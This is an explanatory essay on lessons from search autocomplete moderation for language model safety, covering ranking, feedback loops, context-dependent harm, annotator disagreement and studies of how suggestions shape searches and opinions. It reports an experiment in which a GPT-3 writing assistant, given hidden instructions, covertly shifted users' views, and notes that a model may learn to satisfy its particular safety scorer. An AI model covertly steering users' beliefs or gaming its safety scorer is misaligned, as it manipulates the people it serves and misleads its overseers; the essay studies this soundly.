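# Lessons from search engine autocomplete moderation for language model safety

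## What is autocomplete, and how does it differ from a language model?

Autocomplete is a search engine feature that offers complete queries while a person is still typing. In Google's own example, someone who enters "san f" sees a drop-down list with entries such as "san f[rancisco weather]" and "san f[ernando mission]", and can pick one instead of typing the rest. (Square brackets mark the part that the search engine adds.) The typed part is called the prefix, and each entry is called a suggestion, though Google prefers "prediction". *A Survey of Query Auto Completion in Information Retrieval* (Cai and de Rijke, 2016) traces the idea to a 1968 method for saving programmers keystrokes and to typing aids for people with physical disabilities. Autocomplete reached the general public through web search around 2004, when Google launched Google Suggest. By 2014, people who picked suggestions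 on Yahoo were saving more than half of their keystrokes on English queries.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also continues text that a person has begun, but it can write for pages. For much of the time since 2004, search companies have withheld suggestions that defame people, demean groups or steer users towards harm, so they met some of the problems of language model safety early, on a smaller and simpler system. How much of their experience applies to language models depends on how similar the two systems are.

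### From keystroke to list

When a dog owner types "can dogs eat", the search engine draws its suggestions from the query log, its record of past searches. Reading the whole log at every keystroke would take too long, so the engine builds an index in advance, typically a tree in which each branch adds one character. Everaert, Patki and colleagues (2024) built such a tree from Amazon's product searches in *AmazonQAC*. In their tree, following "t" and then "o" leads toward "toaster" and "toilet paper". Each path ends with a complete query and a count of how often people have searched for it.

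The simplest way to order the candidates is by that count. Write C(p) for the set of logged queries that begin with prefix p, and f(q) for the number of times query q occurs in the log. Then

score(q) = f(q) ÷ (the sum of f over all queries in C(p))

and the engine shows the highest scores first. (Cai and de Rijke divide by the count of all logged queries instead, which changes the scores but not the order.) With invented numbers: if the log holds "can dogs eat grapes" 420 times, "can dogs eat bananas" 400 times, "can dogs eat cheese" 130 times and "can dogs eat snow" 50 times, the sum is 1,000 and the scores are 0.42, 0.40, 0.13 and 0.05. A query like "dog food", however popular, plays no part, because it does not begin with the prefix. If the list has room for three suggestions, snow never appears.

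Real engines adjust this order to reflect recent popularity, because totals from several years of searches rank new queries too low. Searches for "MH17" jumped in July 2014 when the airliner with that flight number crashed, and an engine that ranked only by long-run totals would have been slow to suggest the query. Engines also adjust for place and language. Google's 2020 account of the feature gives the example of "driving test", which brings up different towns in California and Ontario, and the spelling "centre" for users in Ontario. Some engines also move a person's own earlier searches up the list.

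Before suggestions appear, filters remove those that the company considers violent, hateful, disparaging or otherwise against its rules. This suppression applies only to the list of suggestions, so the user can still type the full query and search for it. When Cai and de Rijke wrote, Google showed at most four of the remaining suggestions, Bing eight and Yahoo ten.

### How suggestions feed the log

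When someone picks a suggestion, the search engine runs it as a query and logs it, and the next ranking counts it. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) defines a feedback loop, for ranking systems in general, as one that makes past rankings look better matched to people's preferences than they are, so that each new model learns from data the last one skewed. The main cause is position bias, which is people's tendency to look less at items further down a list, regardless of their content.

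Autocomplete users strongly favour the suggestions at the top of the list. Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014), in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, analysed about 1.6 million queries from Bing and found that people used the second suggestion less than 40% as often as the first. They could not tell whether people chose the first suggestion because of its position or because it was usually the better one. Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues, in *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*, separated the two explanations by giving people 14 search tasks and shuffling the suggestions at random for some of the tasks. The participants favoured the top of the list whether or not the suggestions were shuffled.

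Suppose another 1,000 people type the same prefix as the dog owner and see the same list. Half ignore the list and type what they want, in the same proportions as before. The other half choose a suggestion, picking the second 40% as often as the first. These numbers are also invented.

| Query | Already in the log | Typed in full | Picked from the list | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can dogs eat grapes | 420 | 210 | 300 | 930 |
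| can dogs eat bananas | 400 | 200 | 120 | 720 |
| can dogs eat cheese | 130 | 65 | 80 | 275 |
| can dogs eat snow | 50 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

Grapes' lead over bananas grows from 20 searches to 210, although the people who typed their own searches were no more interested in grapes than before. Snow's share of the log falls from 5% to under 4% because it isn't on the list for people to pick. The gap would grow faster if the engine gave extra weight to recent searches.

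Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, calls this a "destructive feedback loop" when the suggestion is offensive. People may click it because it confuses or stuns them, and the log records that click the same way as real interest. Hiemstra infers the loop from the design of such systems and does not measure it in a working search engine, which would require access to a company's private log. Simulations of recommender systems (the software that picks products or films to show a customer) found a similar effect. In the studies surveyed in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), popular items became more popular and unpopular ones less so.

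The loop comes from drawing suggestions from query logs, but they can also come from other sources. Hiemstra built suggestions from the clickable text of links on web pages and compared them with log-based ones on old AOL searches. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which scores each test 1 if the query the person wanted is first in the list, one half if it is second, and so on, then averages the scores. The log-based suggestions scored slightly higher after one typed word (0.271 against 0.251), but those from link text scored higher after two (0.415 against 0.354). Hiemstra concedes that links can be manipulated too, but clicking a suggestion does not create a link.

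### Suggestions that nobody has searched for

Autocomplete that draws only on logged queries cannot suggest anything for a prefix missing from the log, and such prefixes are common. In *Query Auto-Completion for Rare Prefixes*, Mitra and Craswell (2015) tested prefixes of at least one whole word from AOL's log and found that about half had not appeared in the earlier data. To build suggestions for such prefixes, they cut every logged query into its possible endings, so that "bank of america" yields "america", "of america" and the whole phrase, and kept the most frequent endings. Given the prefix "cheap flights fro", the system takes the unfinished last word, "fro", finds a popular ending that starts with those letters, such as "from seattle", and suggests "cheap flights from seattle", which possibly nobody has ever searched for. A second model then ranks these synthetic suggestions alongside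 those taken directly from the log.

On the unseen prefixes, plain popularity ranking scored zero and the new system scored 0.18. Over all prefixes, the best version raised the score from about 0.14 to 0.25. The method also produced "cheapest flights from seattle to [airport]", which makes no sense as a whole, even though people fly to airports and "to airport" is a reasonable way to end a query. Mitra and Craswell did not measure how often the method produces such completions.

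Google does something similar with long queries. Few people have searched for the name of the thing at the front of a particular object, but many have searched for "the front of a ship", so the engine can complete the last part of the query separately. Google also says on its help page that some predictions draw on "word patterns found across the web" as well as on real searches. A suggestion is usually something other people have searched for, as users naturally assume, but not always, and the list does not mark the exceptions.

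According to Microsoft's *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing*, Bing began using a language model in 2020 to write the rest of the phrase for longer prefixes, such as "best way to repair burnt", as the user typed. Before then, it could finish only the current word of such a query. Past queries still supplied the suggestions for the most frequent prefixes.

### How a language model writes

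A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text by adjusting its internal numbers, over and over, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. There is no stored list of finished answers to rank. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

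P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

where every factor also depends on the question. Asked "Can dogs eat grapes?", a model might give "No" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, then a comma 0.7, then "grapes" 0.5. The chance of an answer that opens "No, grapes" is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. These figures are invented too, but they show why the same question can get differently worded answers on different days.

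A model with only this training continues text and may not answer a question. It could reasonably follow the question about grapes with more questions about dogs. So developers train it further, as Apple did with an autocomplete system. In *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the entire list of suggestions for a search engine for mobile apps. They first trained it on about 50,000 examples of good lists. Then they had it write several lists for the same prefix, scored each list for relevance, safety and four other qualities, and adjusted the model to make the better list in a pair more probable and the worse one less probable, while limiting how much the model changed overall. In the larger of their two models, this second step cut the share of prefixes with at least one unsafe suggestion from 1.01% to 0.65%.

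The older system, which ranked queries from the log, had a rate of 0.37%. Its rate was lower partly because it offered suggestions for only 84.6% of prefixes, compared with 93.0% for the finished new system, and a prefix with no suggestions can't produce an unsafe one. Among prefixes that did get suggestions, the rates were still roughly 0.44% for the older system and 0.70% for the new one. The true gap may be wider, because the program that judged safety in this test was also one of the scorers in training, and a model may learn to satisfy its particular scorer. In a live trial on 10% of the traffic, users typed 5.44% fewer characters with the new system.

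The log is still useful. When Everaert and colleagues asked a general-purpose language model for ten suggestions per prefix, the list included the shopper's eventual query in 21.2% of cases, compared with 25.3% for a plain prefix tree. A smaller model that they had trained on Amazon's log reached 32.3%, and 37.0% when they also gave it the shopper's earlier searches.

Developers of chatbots use the same two kinds of further training on whole answers, with people or other models as judges. Some of the examples teach the model to decline certain requests. Unlike the suppression of a suggestion, a refusal is text that the model writes token by token, so whether it comes can depend on how the user words the request. A refusal also inconveniences the user more. Google admits that its filters withhold some harmless suggestions, particularly around people's names, and defends this caution because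 anyone can still finish typing and search. A user whose harmless request is refused (an over-refusal) has to do without the answer or look for it elsewhere.

### Where the two differ

The boundary between autocomplete and language models has blurred. In *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026), Google announced a new search box with suggestions "that go beyond autocomplete", which VentureBeat described as coaching people towards longer and more detailed questions. A language model also often writes an answer above the search results, called an AI Overview, and users can now ask it follow-up questions. One visit to a search engine may therefore involve both search suggestions and text written by a language model. The comparison is clearest between suggestions drawn purely from a search log and a chatbot's answers.

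Autocomplete and language models also differ in how many outputs they can produce. For their Bing experiments, Mitra and Craswell drew whole-query suggestions from a list of about a million. A company could have software check every entry on such a list before anyone sees it, and have people read the popular ones. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can in principle produce 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to check in advance.

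Autocomplete and language models also differ in who seems to be speaking. Google maintains that predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", but grants that people sometimes take them that way, and lawsuits over suggestions have depended on that point. A dog owner who sees the prediction "can dogs eat [grapes]" learns, at most, that other people have wondered the same thing. A language model's reply, "No, grapes can poison dogs", is an answer, and the owner will probably act on it.

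| | Log-based autocomplete | Language model as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of output | A few words | From one word to many pages |
| Size of the output space | A finite list, perhaps a million queries, plus joined fragments | Too large to list |
| Source of the words | Mostly other people's past searches | The model composes them from patterns in its training text |
| What the user asked for | Nothing yet; the list appears during typing | An answer or a piece of work |
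| How the output reads | As a question that others have asked | As a statement by the system |

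## How can a suggestion be harmful when its words are not?

"Girls are" and "bad at math" can each appear in reasonable searches, but the suggestion "girls are [bad at math]" repeats a stereotype. A company that checks the prefix and the ending separately will miss whatever harm comes from combining them.

Compositional harm comes from combining parts that are each harmless alone. Anyone who reads the whole of "girls are [bad at math]" can see the problem. Contextual harm depends on the setting, such as whom the query names, who reads it, where and when they read it, and what they had typed so far. "Serial killer [name]" is an ordinary search if the name belongs to a convicted murderer, but possibly defamation if it belongs to someone who has never hurt anyone. A filter that reads whole queries could in principle learn to catch compositional harm, but it would need information from outside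 the query to catch contextual harm.

Both examples come from *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (2020), by Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues at Microsoft. They collected examples from Bing's search log, earlier research, news stories and their own use of search engines, so the collection shows what can go wrong, but not how often. They count a suggestion as problematic if it may be "unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory, or biased", or may promote deceit, misinformation or some other harm. The word "unexpectedly" matters because what users expect depends on what they have typed.

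### How the setting changes the harm

A word like "scum" is offensive in "(person) is [scum]", where "(person)" stands for any name, but harmless in "what is pond [scum]". Suppose a company can only approve or ban prefixes and endings separately. If it bans "scum", people asking about ponds lose a good suggestion. If it bans "(person) is", fans lose "(person) is [back]", a normal search when a singer returns to the stage. If it bans neither, the insult appears. Separate decisions can't handle all three queries correctly, so the company has to judge the prefix and the ending together.

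Judging the typed text and its completion together can still fail if the checker sees only the finished query. Hazen and colleagues give the example "why do teens [commit suicide]". Parents, teachers and researchers have good reason to ask this question. But someone who has typed "why do teens" may only want to know why they sleep so late, and nothing in those words points to suicide. The same suggestion would be no surprise after "why do teens commit s". A search engine could offer the query after many different prefixes, and it may be unwelcome after some and helpful after others. "Can you purchase [a gun online]" and "what does the [bible say about abortion]" raise the same difficulty.

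The harm also depends on who is reading. The suggestion "What is it like [to lose a child]" could distress a bereaved parent who was typing something else, while most users would ignore it. The search engine usually can't identify which users a suggestion would distress, and many people wouldn't want it to.

Researchers have studied this dependence on the reader more closely in email, where software suggests short replies to incoming messages. In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, then asked crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to judge systematically varied email exchanges. The relationship between the correspondents and the presence of a greeting both affected how people judged the messages. One interviewee thought "Hi" was fine in a reply to their mother but not to their boss. The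 researchers had also looked at records of which replies Outlook users clicked, but could learn little from them about how people felt about the suggestions. Search logs have the same limit, because they don't record when someone is bothered by a suggestion but keeps typing.

A checker needs some knowledge of society to see how "girls should play [softball]" could be harmful. Nothing is wrong with girls playing softball, but Hazen and colleagues argue that the suggestion can subtly reinforce the idea that girls should not play baseball, historically a boys' sport, whereas "girls should play [baseball]" could encourage them to ignore that idea. To notice this, a checker has to think of the sport that the suggestion leaves out. The example is debatable, since a girl looking for a team might find the softball suggestion useful. A pattern would be stronger evidence. If an engine regularly suggested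 softball for girls and baseball for boys, the bias would be plain even to someone who would accept each suggestion on its own, but finding that pattern requires comparing suggestions across many queries.

Other cases depend on facts. For "serial killer [name]", Hazen and colleagues recommend that the search engine check the name against a trusted knowledge base before it shows the suggestion. That would work for famous murderers, but most private individuals have no entry in such a database, so the cautious rule is to withhold the suggestion unless the engine can confirm it. False labels are harder to catch when they are not insults. Barack Obama's political opponents falsely called him a Muslim to turn voters who distrusted Muslims against him. A list of offensive words would not include "Muslim", and should not. The same is true of "communist" in "(person) is a [communist]", which some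 politicians would accept as a fair description.

Knowing the facts can also show that a suggestion that looks bad is harmless. "Prince William [trash]" reads like abuse of the heir to the British throne, but the people searching for it are probably looking for trash collection in Prince William County, Virginia. "Stupid girl [jennifer nettles]" refers to a song by Jennifer Nettles. A filter that withheld either of these harmless suggestions because of its words would be making a false suppression.

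The meaning of "black and tan" depends on the country. In the United States it is a drink of two layered beers. In Ireland it is the name of a force that Britain sent to suppress the independence movement, and people there use it mainly as a term of abuse because the force was brutal. A search engine that already adjusts its suggestions by location could treat the phrase differently in the two countries. But location is only a rough substitute for knowing the reader, since an Irish person in Boston may still dislike the phrase and an American visiting Dublin may be looking for the drink.

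Whether an engine should suppress a suggestion can change over time. When a prominent person insults someone in public, the insult becomes news and people have a legitimate reason to search for it. Hazen and colleagues suggest that an engine might allow the query while the story is current and suppress it afterwards. They also see less need to protect people who died long ago, since someone who searches for "was woodrow wilson [a racist]" is more likely to be studying history than trying to damage a reputation.

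Finally, a list of suggestions can mislead even if every entry in it is acceptable. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a polarising politician whose unfiltered suggestions call the person a liar, a joke, evil and a moron. After a filter removes these, the list runs "(person) is [back]", "[right]", "[awesome]", "[king]" and "[great]". Each is harmless, but together they look like an advertisement, and users may suspect that the company favours the politician. The researchers propose dropping the praise along with the abuse and keeping only neutral queries.

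### Testing suggestions with and without their prefix

Collected examples can show that context matters, but they depend on what the collectors happened to notice. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) put that question to crowd workers. Using real search logs, they systematically varied the prefix, the user's possible intent and the list of suggestions. They then compared the reasons a suggestion might seem problematic with an inventory of known types of problematic suggestions.

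The query about teenagers shows how the prefix, the user's intent and the rest of the list might each change someone's judgement. People might object to the query after "why do teens" but accept it after "why do teens commit". They might also accept it once they hear that the user is writing a report on suicide prevention. The rest of the list could matter because a single grave entry stands out among questions about sleep and homework, while a list of only grave entries gives a darker picture of teenagers.

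A suggestion can match the user's intent and still be harmful. Hazen and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that garlic cures cancer. "Garlic [cures cancer]" is what this person wants to search for, so it is an excellent suggestion by the usual measures of relevance. But it also encourages a belief that could lead a patient to refuse treatment.

Olteanu and colleagues used their results to separate suggestions that are problematic on their own from those that are problematic for a particular prefix. An insult such as "(person) is [scum]" would belong to the first group whatever the user had typed, and the query about teenagers would belong to the second. They found both kinds, in different proportions. People objected to suggestions in a wide range of situations, sometimes because of the context in which they appeared. Suggestions that seemed problematic only for certain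 prefixes were common enough for the researchers to warn that the usual ways of labelling data could overlook them.

They made the comparison both for common topics and for data voids, which are topics that few people search for or that have little reliable material. They call the topics that few people search for "search voids". Because autocomplete ranks suggestions by popularity, a handful of searches can determine what it suggests on these topics. Suppose six people, or one person six times, search for something malicious. If the log already holds 1,000 other searches that start with the same prefix, the malicious query has about 0.6% of the total and will probably never reach the list of suggestions. If the log holds only four others, it has 60% and goes to the top. This can happen without a deliberate attack. Hazen and colleagues point out that small and unusual groups of users often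 account for most of the searches on a rare topic, so the suggestions shown to other people who type the same prefix may reflect those groups' interests.

The experiments measured perceptions of harm. Crowd workers were told to imagine a user's intent, which is different from having it. A worker will probably be calmer about a suggestion concerning suicide, for example, than a parent who has lost a child. The judgements may therefore understate some harms, and they may overstate others because people asked to look for problems tend to find more of them than people searching for information. Even so, if people object to a suggestion after one prefix but not after another, the suggestion alone can't explain the difference.

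### Counting the pairs

If harm depends on the pair of prefix and ending, someone has to judge pairs. Checking 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 endings separately requires 2,000 judgements, but checking every pair requires 1,000,000.

At ten seconds a judgement, one person could finish the 2,000 separate judgements in under six hours. The million paired ones would take about 2,800 hours, or nearly 70 working weeks of 40 hours. The gap widens as the system grows, because each new ending adds one judgement to the separate check and 1,000 to the paired one. If the verdict also depends on which of ten countries the reader is in, the million becomes ten million. Text with more than two parts multiplies the count again, so the problem is much worse for the long answers of language models.

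No company needs to check all million pairs, because most are nonsense, such as "what is pond [a gun online]", and others are so rare that hardly anyone would see them. An engine that suggests only logged queries can check its finite list in advance, but checking complete queries does not determine which prefixes the engine should suggest each one after. Search queries average four or five words, and a five-word query can follow four different whole-word prefixes. A million such queries therefore produce four million pairs, even if the engine waits for the user to finish each word.

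Some pairs of prefix and ending also form only when a user starts typing, as when Mitra and Craswell's system assembles suggestions from fragments. A reviewer could have approved the prefix in one query and the ending in another without ever seeing the two together. Compositional harm is most likely to get past a careful company in this situation, because neither part has been flagged before.

A program trained on labelled queries can reduce the work by extending people's judgements to similar queries. Someone who has judged "(person) is [scum]" for a few names then does not need to judge it for every name. How well this works depends on what people saw when they labelled the queries.

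### What the labels leave out

Companies that train filters usually pay people, called annotators, to mark example queries as problematic or acceptable. The simplest method is to show each annotator one complete query and ask for one verdict. An annotator who sees "why do teens commit suicide" may well accept it, since it is a reasonable question. The label then applies to the query after every prefix, including "why do teens". The annotator judged the query reasonably, but was not shown the prefix, which affects whether the suggestion is harmful.

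If the annotator instead rejects the query because suicide is a sensitive subject, the engine withholds it from everyone, including someone who has typed nearly all of it. With one label per query, the company can't spare users who would be surprised by the suggestion and still show it to those who want it.

A filter trained on labels that ignore the prefix the user typed can't learn which suggestions are harmful only after that prefix. Testing the filter will not reveal the gap if the test queries were labelled in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of an engine's suggestions are harmful on their own and 10 are harmful only after the prefix. A filter that removes the 20 and leaves the 10 has caught two thirds of the harmful suggestions. Measured against labels that ignore the prefix, it would get a perfect score, and the company would have no reason to look further. Olteanu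 and colleagues worry about this kind of gap.

User reports only partly correct for this problem. According to Hazen and colleagues, users tend to report the most glaring cases, so harms that depend on culture or context can go unreported. Showing annotators the prefix along with the suggestion would help more, but each query would then need several judgements, as described in the previous section. A company could limit the number by asking for extra judgements only on sensitive subjects and testing those queries after short, harmless prefixes.

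### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree even when they can see the prefix, and companies commonly resolve these disagreements by majority vote. If four out of five people mark a crude insult as offensive, the fifth probably misread it, so voting works well for careless mistakes like this. But it works badly when the only person who objects knows something the other four don't.

"Black and tan" would be such a case. Suppose one annotator in ten knows the Irish meaning and marks the phrase as offensive, and the company picks five annotators at random for each query. The chance that at least one objects is 41%, but the chance that a majority does is under 1%. So quite often an annotator would flag the phrase and be outvoted. Hiring more annotators from the same population would make the majority even more likely to miss the problem. With 25 annotators, the chance that at least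 one objects is 93%, but the chance that a majority does is less than one in a million.

If the company instead suppressed every suggestion that even one annotator marks as offensive, it would also suppress harmless ones, because people sometimes object by mistake or for poor reasons. If each of five annotators wrongly marked 5% of harmless suggestions, this rule would suppress about 23% of all harmless suggestions. Hazen and colleagues discuss "(person) is [gay]", which someone who is openly gay may regard as a plain description and someone hostile to gay people may regard as a grave insult. Counting the objections does not reveal whether they come from people whom the suggestion would hurt or from people who dislike those it describes. When only one annotator objects, it is more promising to have someone find out why.

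A majority can also judge harmless language to be harmful. VentureBeat's *Text autocompletion systems aim to ease our lives but there are risks* describes research from the Allen Institute for AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington, which found that annotators were more likely to label phrases in African American English as toxic than equivalent phrases in general American English, although speakers of African American English understood the phrases as harmless. A filter trained on those labels would wrongly suppress some of that group's ordinary speech. Jigsaw, a Google sister company that works on online abuse, also found that annotators who identified as African American or LGBTQ+ labelled text differently from those who did not. Hazen and colleagues recommend more varied teams for designing and running moderation. Such a team is more likely to include someone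 who recognises a problem, but that person can still be outvoted if the company decides by simple majority.

Some disagreement is about values, and better information would not remove it. Jhaver (2026), in *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, interviewed 20 regular users of search engines. They broadly agreed that companies should remove plainly bad suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content. Several kinds of less obvious harm also troubled them, including stereotypes about social groups. But they found it hard to decide where to draw the line in unclear cases, or how a company should weigh the quality of information against access to different views. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common these opinions are. In a survey on the moderation of web search more generally, Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh (2024), in *User Attitudes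 to Content Moderation in Web Search*, found that conservative users and those with less trust in search results were more likely to oppose moderation. Annotators whose politics differ from the public's could therefore reach clear majority judgments that many users would reject.

Politics can also affect individual labels. "(Person) is [corrupt]" is a serious accusation against anyone, but Hazen and colleagues warn that annotators may judge it more or less harshly depending on what they think of the person. One remedy is to hide the name, so that annotators judge the accusation the same way for everyone. But then they can't tell whether "serial killer [name]" refers to a murderer or to the dentist. The company would have to have some people judge the wording without the name and others check the facts about the person.

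## Do suggestions change what people search for, write or believe?

An insulting suggestion can hurt the person it names even if nobody clicks on it. But companies also suppress suggestions because they might steer people towards dangerous searches or false beliefs, and that reason holds only if suggestions influence the people who see them. Experiments show fairly clearly that suggestions influence what people search for and what they write. Some also show that people's beliefs change straight after they write with a biased assistant, but there is much less evidence that such changes last, and hardly any that a search suggestion alone causes them.

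### How often people take suggestions

Bayer (2017), in *Wie Nutzer mit Suchvorschlägen umgehen* ("How users deal with search suggestions"), recorded the screens and keystrokes of 18 people as they each did 21 search tasks on Google. They took a suggestion in 222 of their 411 queries (54%). The rate was about 62% when they wanted to reach a particular website and about 44% when they wanted information on a subject.

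These rates do not measure how often suggestions changed a search. Someone who means to ask whether dogs can eat grapes, and picks that query from the list halfway through, has only saved some typing. Much of what Bayer recorded looks like this. In about 45% of cases where people took a suggestion, they had already typed 10 to 19 letters, and they seldom edited the suggestion afterwards. Bayer concludes that people tend to take a suggestion only once it matches the whole query they have in mind.

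When people didn't select a suggestion, they typed a query identical or similar to one on the list 79% of the time. Altogether, about nine in ten queries were on the list or close to something on it. Either Google was good at predicting what people already wanted, or the list shaped what they typed, and a recording can't show which. Bayer's participants were also acquaintances working on set tasks, which leaves less room for distraction than an idle search at home.

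Experimenters have to vary the list of suggestions to find out whether it changes the query. Hofmann and colleagues varied the order and found that people favoured the top suggestions even when the order was random. In *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online*, the psychologist Robert Epstein (2017) varied the words. He found that a strongly negative term such as "suicide" attracted more clicks than "fashion" or "holiday", and that a negative term attracted more clicks the higher it appeared in the list. This lends some support to Hiemstra's suspicion that people click on offensive suggestions because they are startling.

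### Suggestions that people see but do not pick

Click counts don't measure any effect on people who read a suggestion and then type something else. The philosophers Miller and Record, in *Responsible epistemic technologies*, argue that this effect matters because exposure is involuntary. Anyone who looks at the screen while typing will see the list, and can't unsee it. Someone searching for the time a television programme airs may learn from the suggestions how the next episode ends.

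"Lessons from search engine autocomplete moderation for language model safety" argues that suggestions change how people look for information. The first woman in space was the Soviet cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova, but Google used to complete "first woman in space" with "Ride", for Sally Ride, the first American woman in space. Some users followed the suggestion and researched the wrong astronaut. Others may stop searching because the list seems to contain the answer, or because an empty list seems to mean there is nothing to find.

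Miller and Record's argument about belief relies on two findings from psychology. People often remember a claim but forget or confuse its source (a source-monitoring error). And a message that people discount at first, because it came with a reason to distrust it, can persuade them more later than it did at the time (the sleeper effect). Suppose someone sees an accusation next to a politician's name in search suggestions and dismisses it as gossip. Months later, they may remember reading the accusation but not that it was only a search suggestion. Suggestions can also raise new worries. American parents ask Google whether their daughter is overweight about twice as often as they ask about a son, and Miller and Record point out that autocomplete can pass this concern on to parents who had never thought about it.

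Suggestions can also help people by correcting their spelling and showing them possibilities they had not considered, and they help dyslexic people search about as well as others do. But older users can find them overwhelming.

Miller and Record did not run an experiment, so their case depends on whether general findings about memory apply to a few words glimpsed while typing. The account of altered inquiry has better support because researchers have observed users following the wrong line of inquiry. The case for the sleeper effect is weaker because psychologists have mostly studied it with persuasive messages, while many suggestions read as questions that somebody else has asked.

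### Negative suggestions and voters

The largest claims about search suggestions come from Epstein's research programme. In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) gave 661 people from across the US basic information about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, because few of them would have had a favourite. Most then saw a mock search engine with one candidate's name already in the search box and four suggestions below it. Clicking on a positive suggestion led to search results that favoured that candidate, and clicking on a negative one led to results that favoured the opponent. A control group saw no suggestions and went straight to biased results. Everyone could read for up to 15 minutes before saying again how they would vote.

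| Suggestions | Search results | Shift in voting preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured the candidate | 37.1% towards the candidate |
| Four positive | Favoured the candidate | 35.6% towards |
| Three positive, one negative | Depended on the click | 1.8% towards |
| Four negative | Favoured the opponent | 43.4% away |

The researchers add 35.6 and 43.4 and conclude that a search engine could turn an even split among undecided voters into a split of roughly 90 to 10. A later version of the study, which the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes, repeats this claim. The figure combines the shifts of two groups who saw opposite things, and no group in the 2018 experiment moved that far.

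A more basic problem is that, in this experiment, the suggestion people clicked determined which biased pages they read. People who saw four positive suggestions shifted no further than people who saw none, so the wording of the suggestions apparently added nothing to the effect of the pages. The result for the mixed list also fits this explanation. The single negative suggestion drew more than 40% of the clicks. If it drew 43%, and everyone then shifted as much as people in the one-sided groups did, the average shift would be 0.57 × 35.6% − 0.43 × 43.4%, or about 1.6%, close to the observed 1.8%. On a real search engine, a query that pairs a candidate with an accusation can bring up rebuttals as well as attacks, so the same click would probably move people less.

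An earlier experiment in the same programme showed undecided voters in India search results that favoured one candidate or another. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* objects that the researchers assumed an equally strong effect on every undecided voter, and that not all voters look up candidates online before they vote. Both objections apply more strongly to the study of suggestions, because a voter would have to search for the candidate, pick the negative suggestion and believe the results.

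The experiment does show that one negative entry can redirect many searches. If people had clicked at random, that entry would have drawn 25% of the clicks. This matters for moderation. If a company suppresses negative suggestions about one candidate but not the opponent, it will send people to different kinds of pages about the two, even if no suggestion changes anyone's mind directly.

### Suggested words in people's writing

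Words that software suggests in an email or a review can reach other readers. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) found that people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text suggestions leaned positive than when they leaned negative. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) also describes this pattern in its summary of research on predictive text. The finding shows an effect on what people write, but not necessarily on what they believe, since a diner who accepts a suggested "delicious" may think no better of the meal.

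In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues measured people's writing and opinions separately. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others, split into two groups, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Whenever the writer paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant began generating a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word. The model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when assisting one group, and that it is bad when assisting the other.

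Five hundred other people then judged the sentences. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences. People with an assistant also wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from it, so most did not simply accept whatever it suggested.

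When the model was instructed only at the start to favour one side, it tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary writing assistant has no such instruction and will often continue in the direction the writer has chosen. The experiment therefore shows what a strongly biased assistant can do, and probably overstates the effect of a typical one in a single sitting. Jakesch and colleagues point out that people use real assistants repeatedly, which could make the effect larger.

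### Whether writers believe what they wrote

After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked all participants whether social media is good for society. In the unassisted group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Across the full range of answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. Both shifts were less than half the effect on the writing itself, which was about 0.5, so some people evidently wrote things they did not come to believe.

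Few people noticed the bias. Only 30% of writers who disagreed with the assistant, and 10% of those who agreed with it, said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. The assistant also affected people's first sentences as much as later ones, whereas good arguments would be expected to persuade people gradually. Jakesch and colleagues think that part of the explanation may be self-perception, in which people without a firm view infer what they think from what they have just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a related explanation, finding that people who write with AI suggestions spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and elaborating the ideas on the screen. They may never think of the objections that would otherwise have occurred to them.

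Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues found a similar effect on more divisive topics, with participants' attitudes again moving towards the AI assistant's position. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

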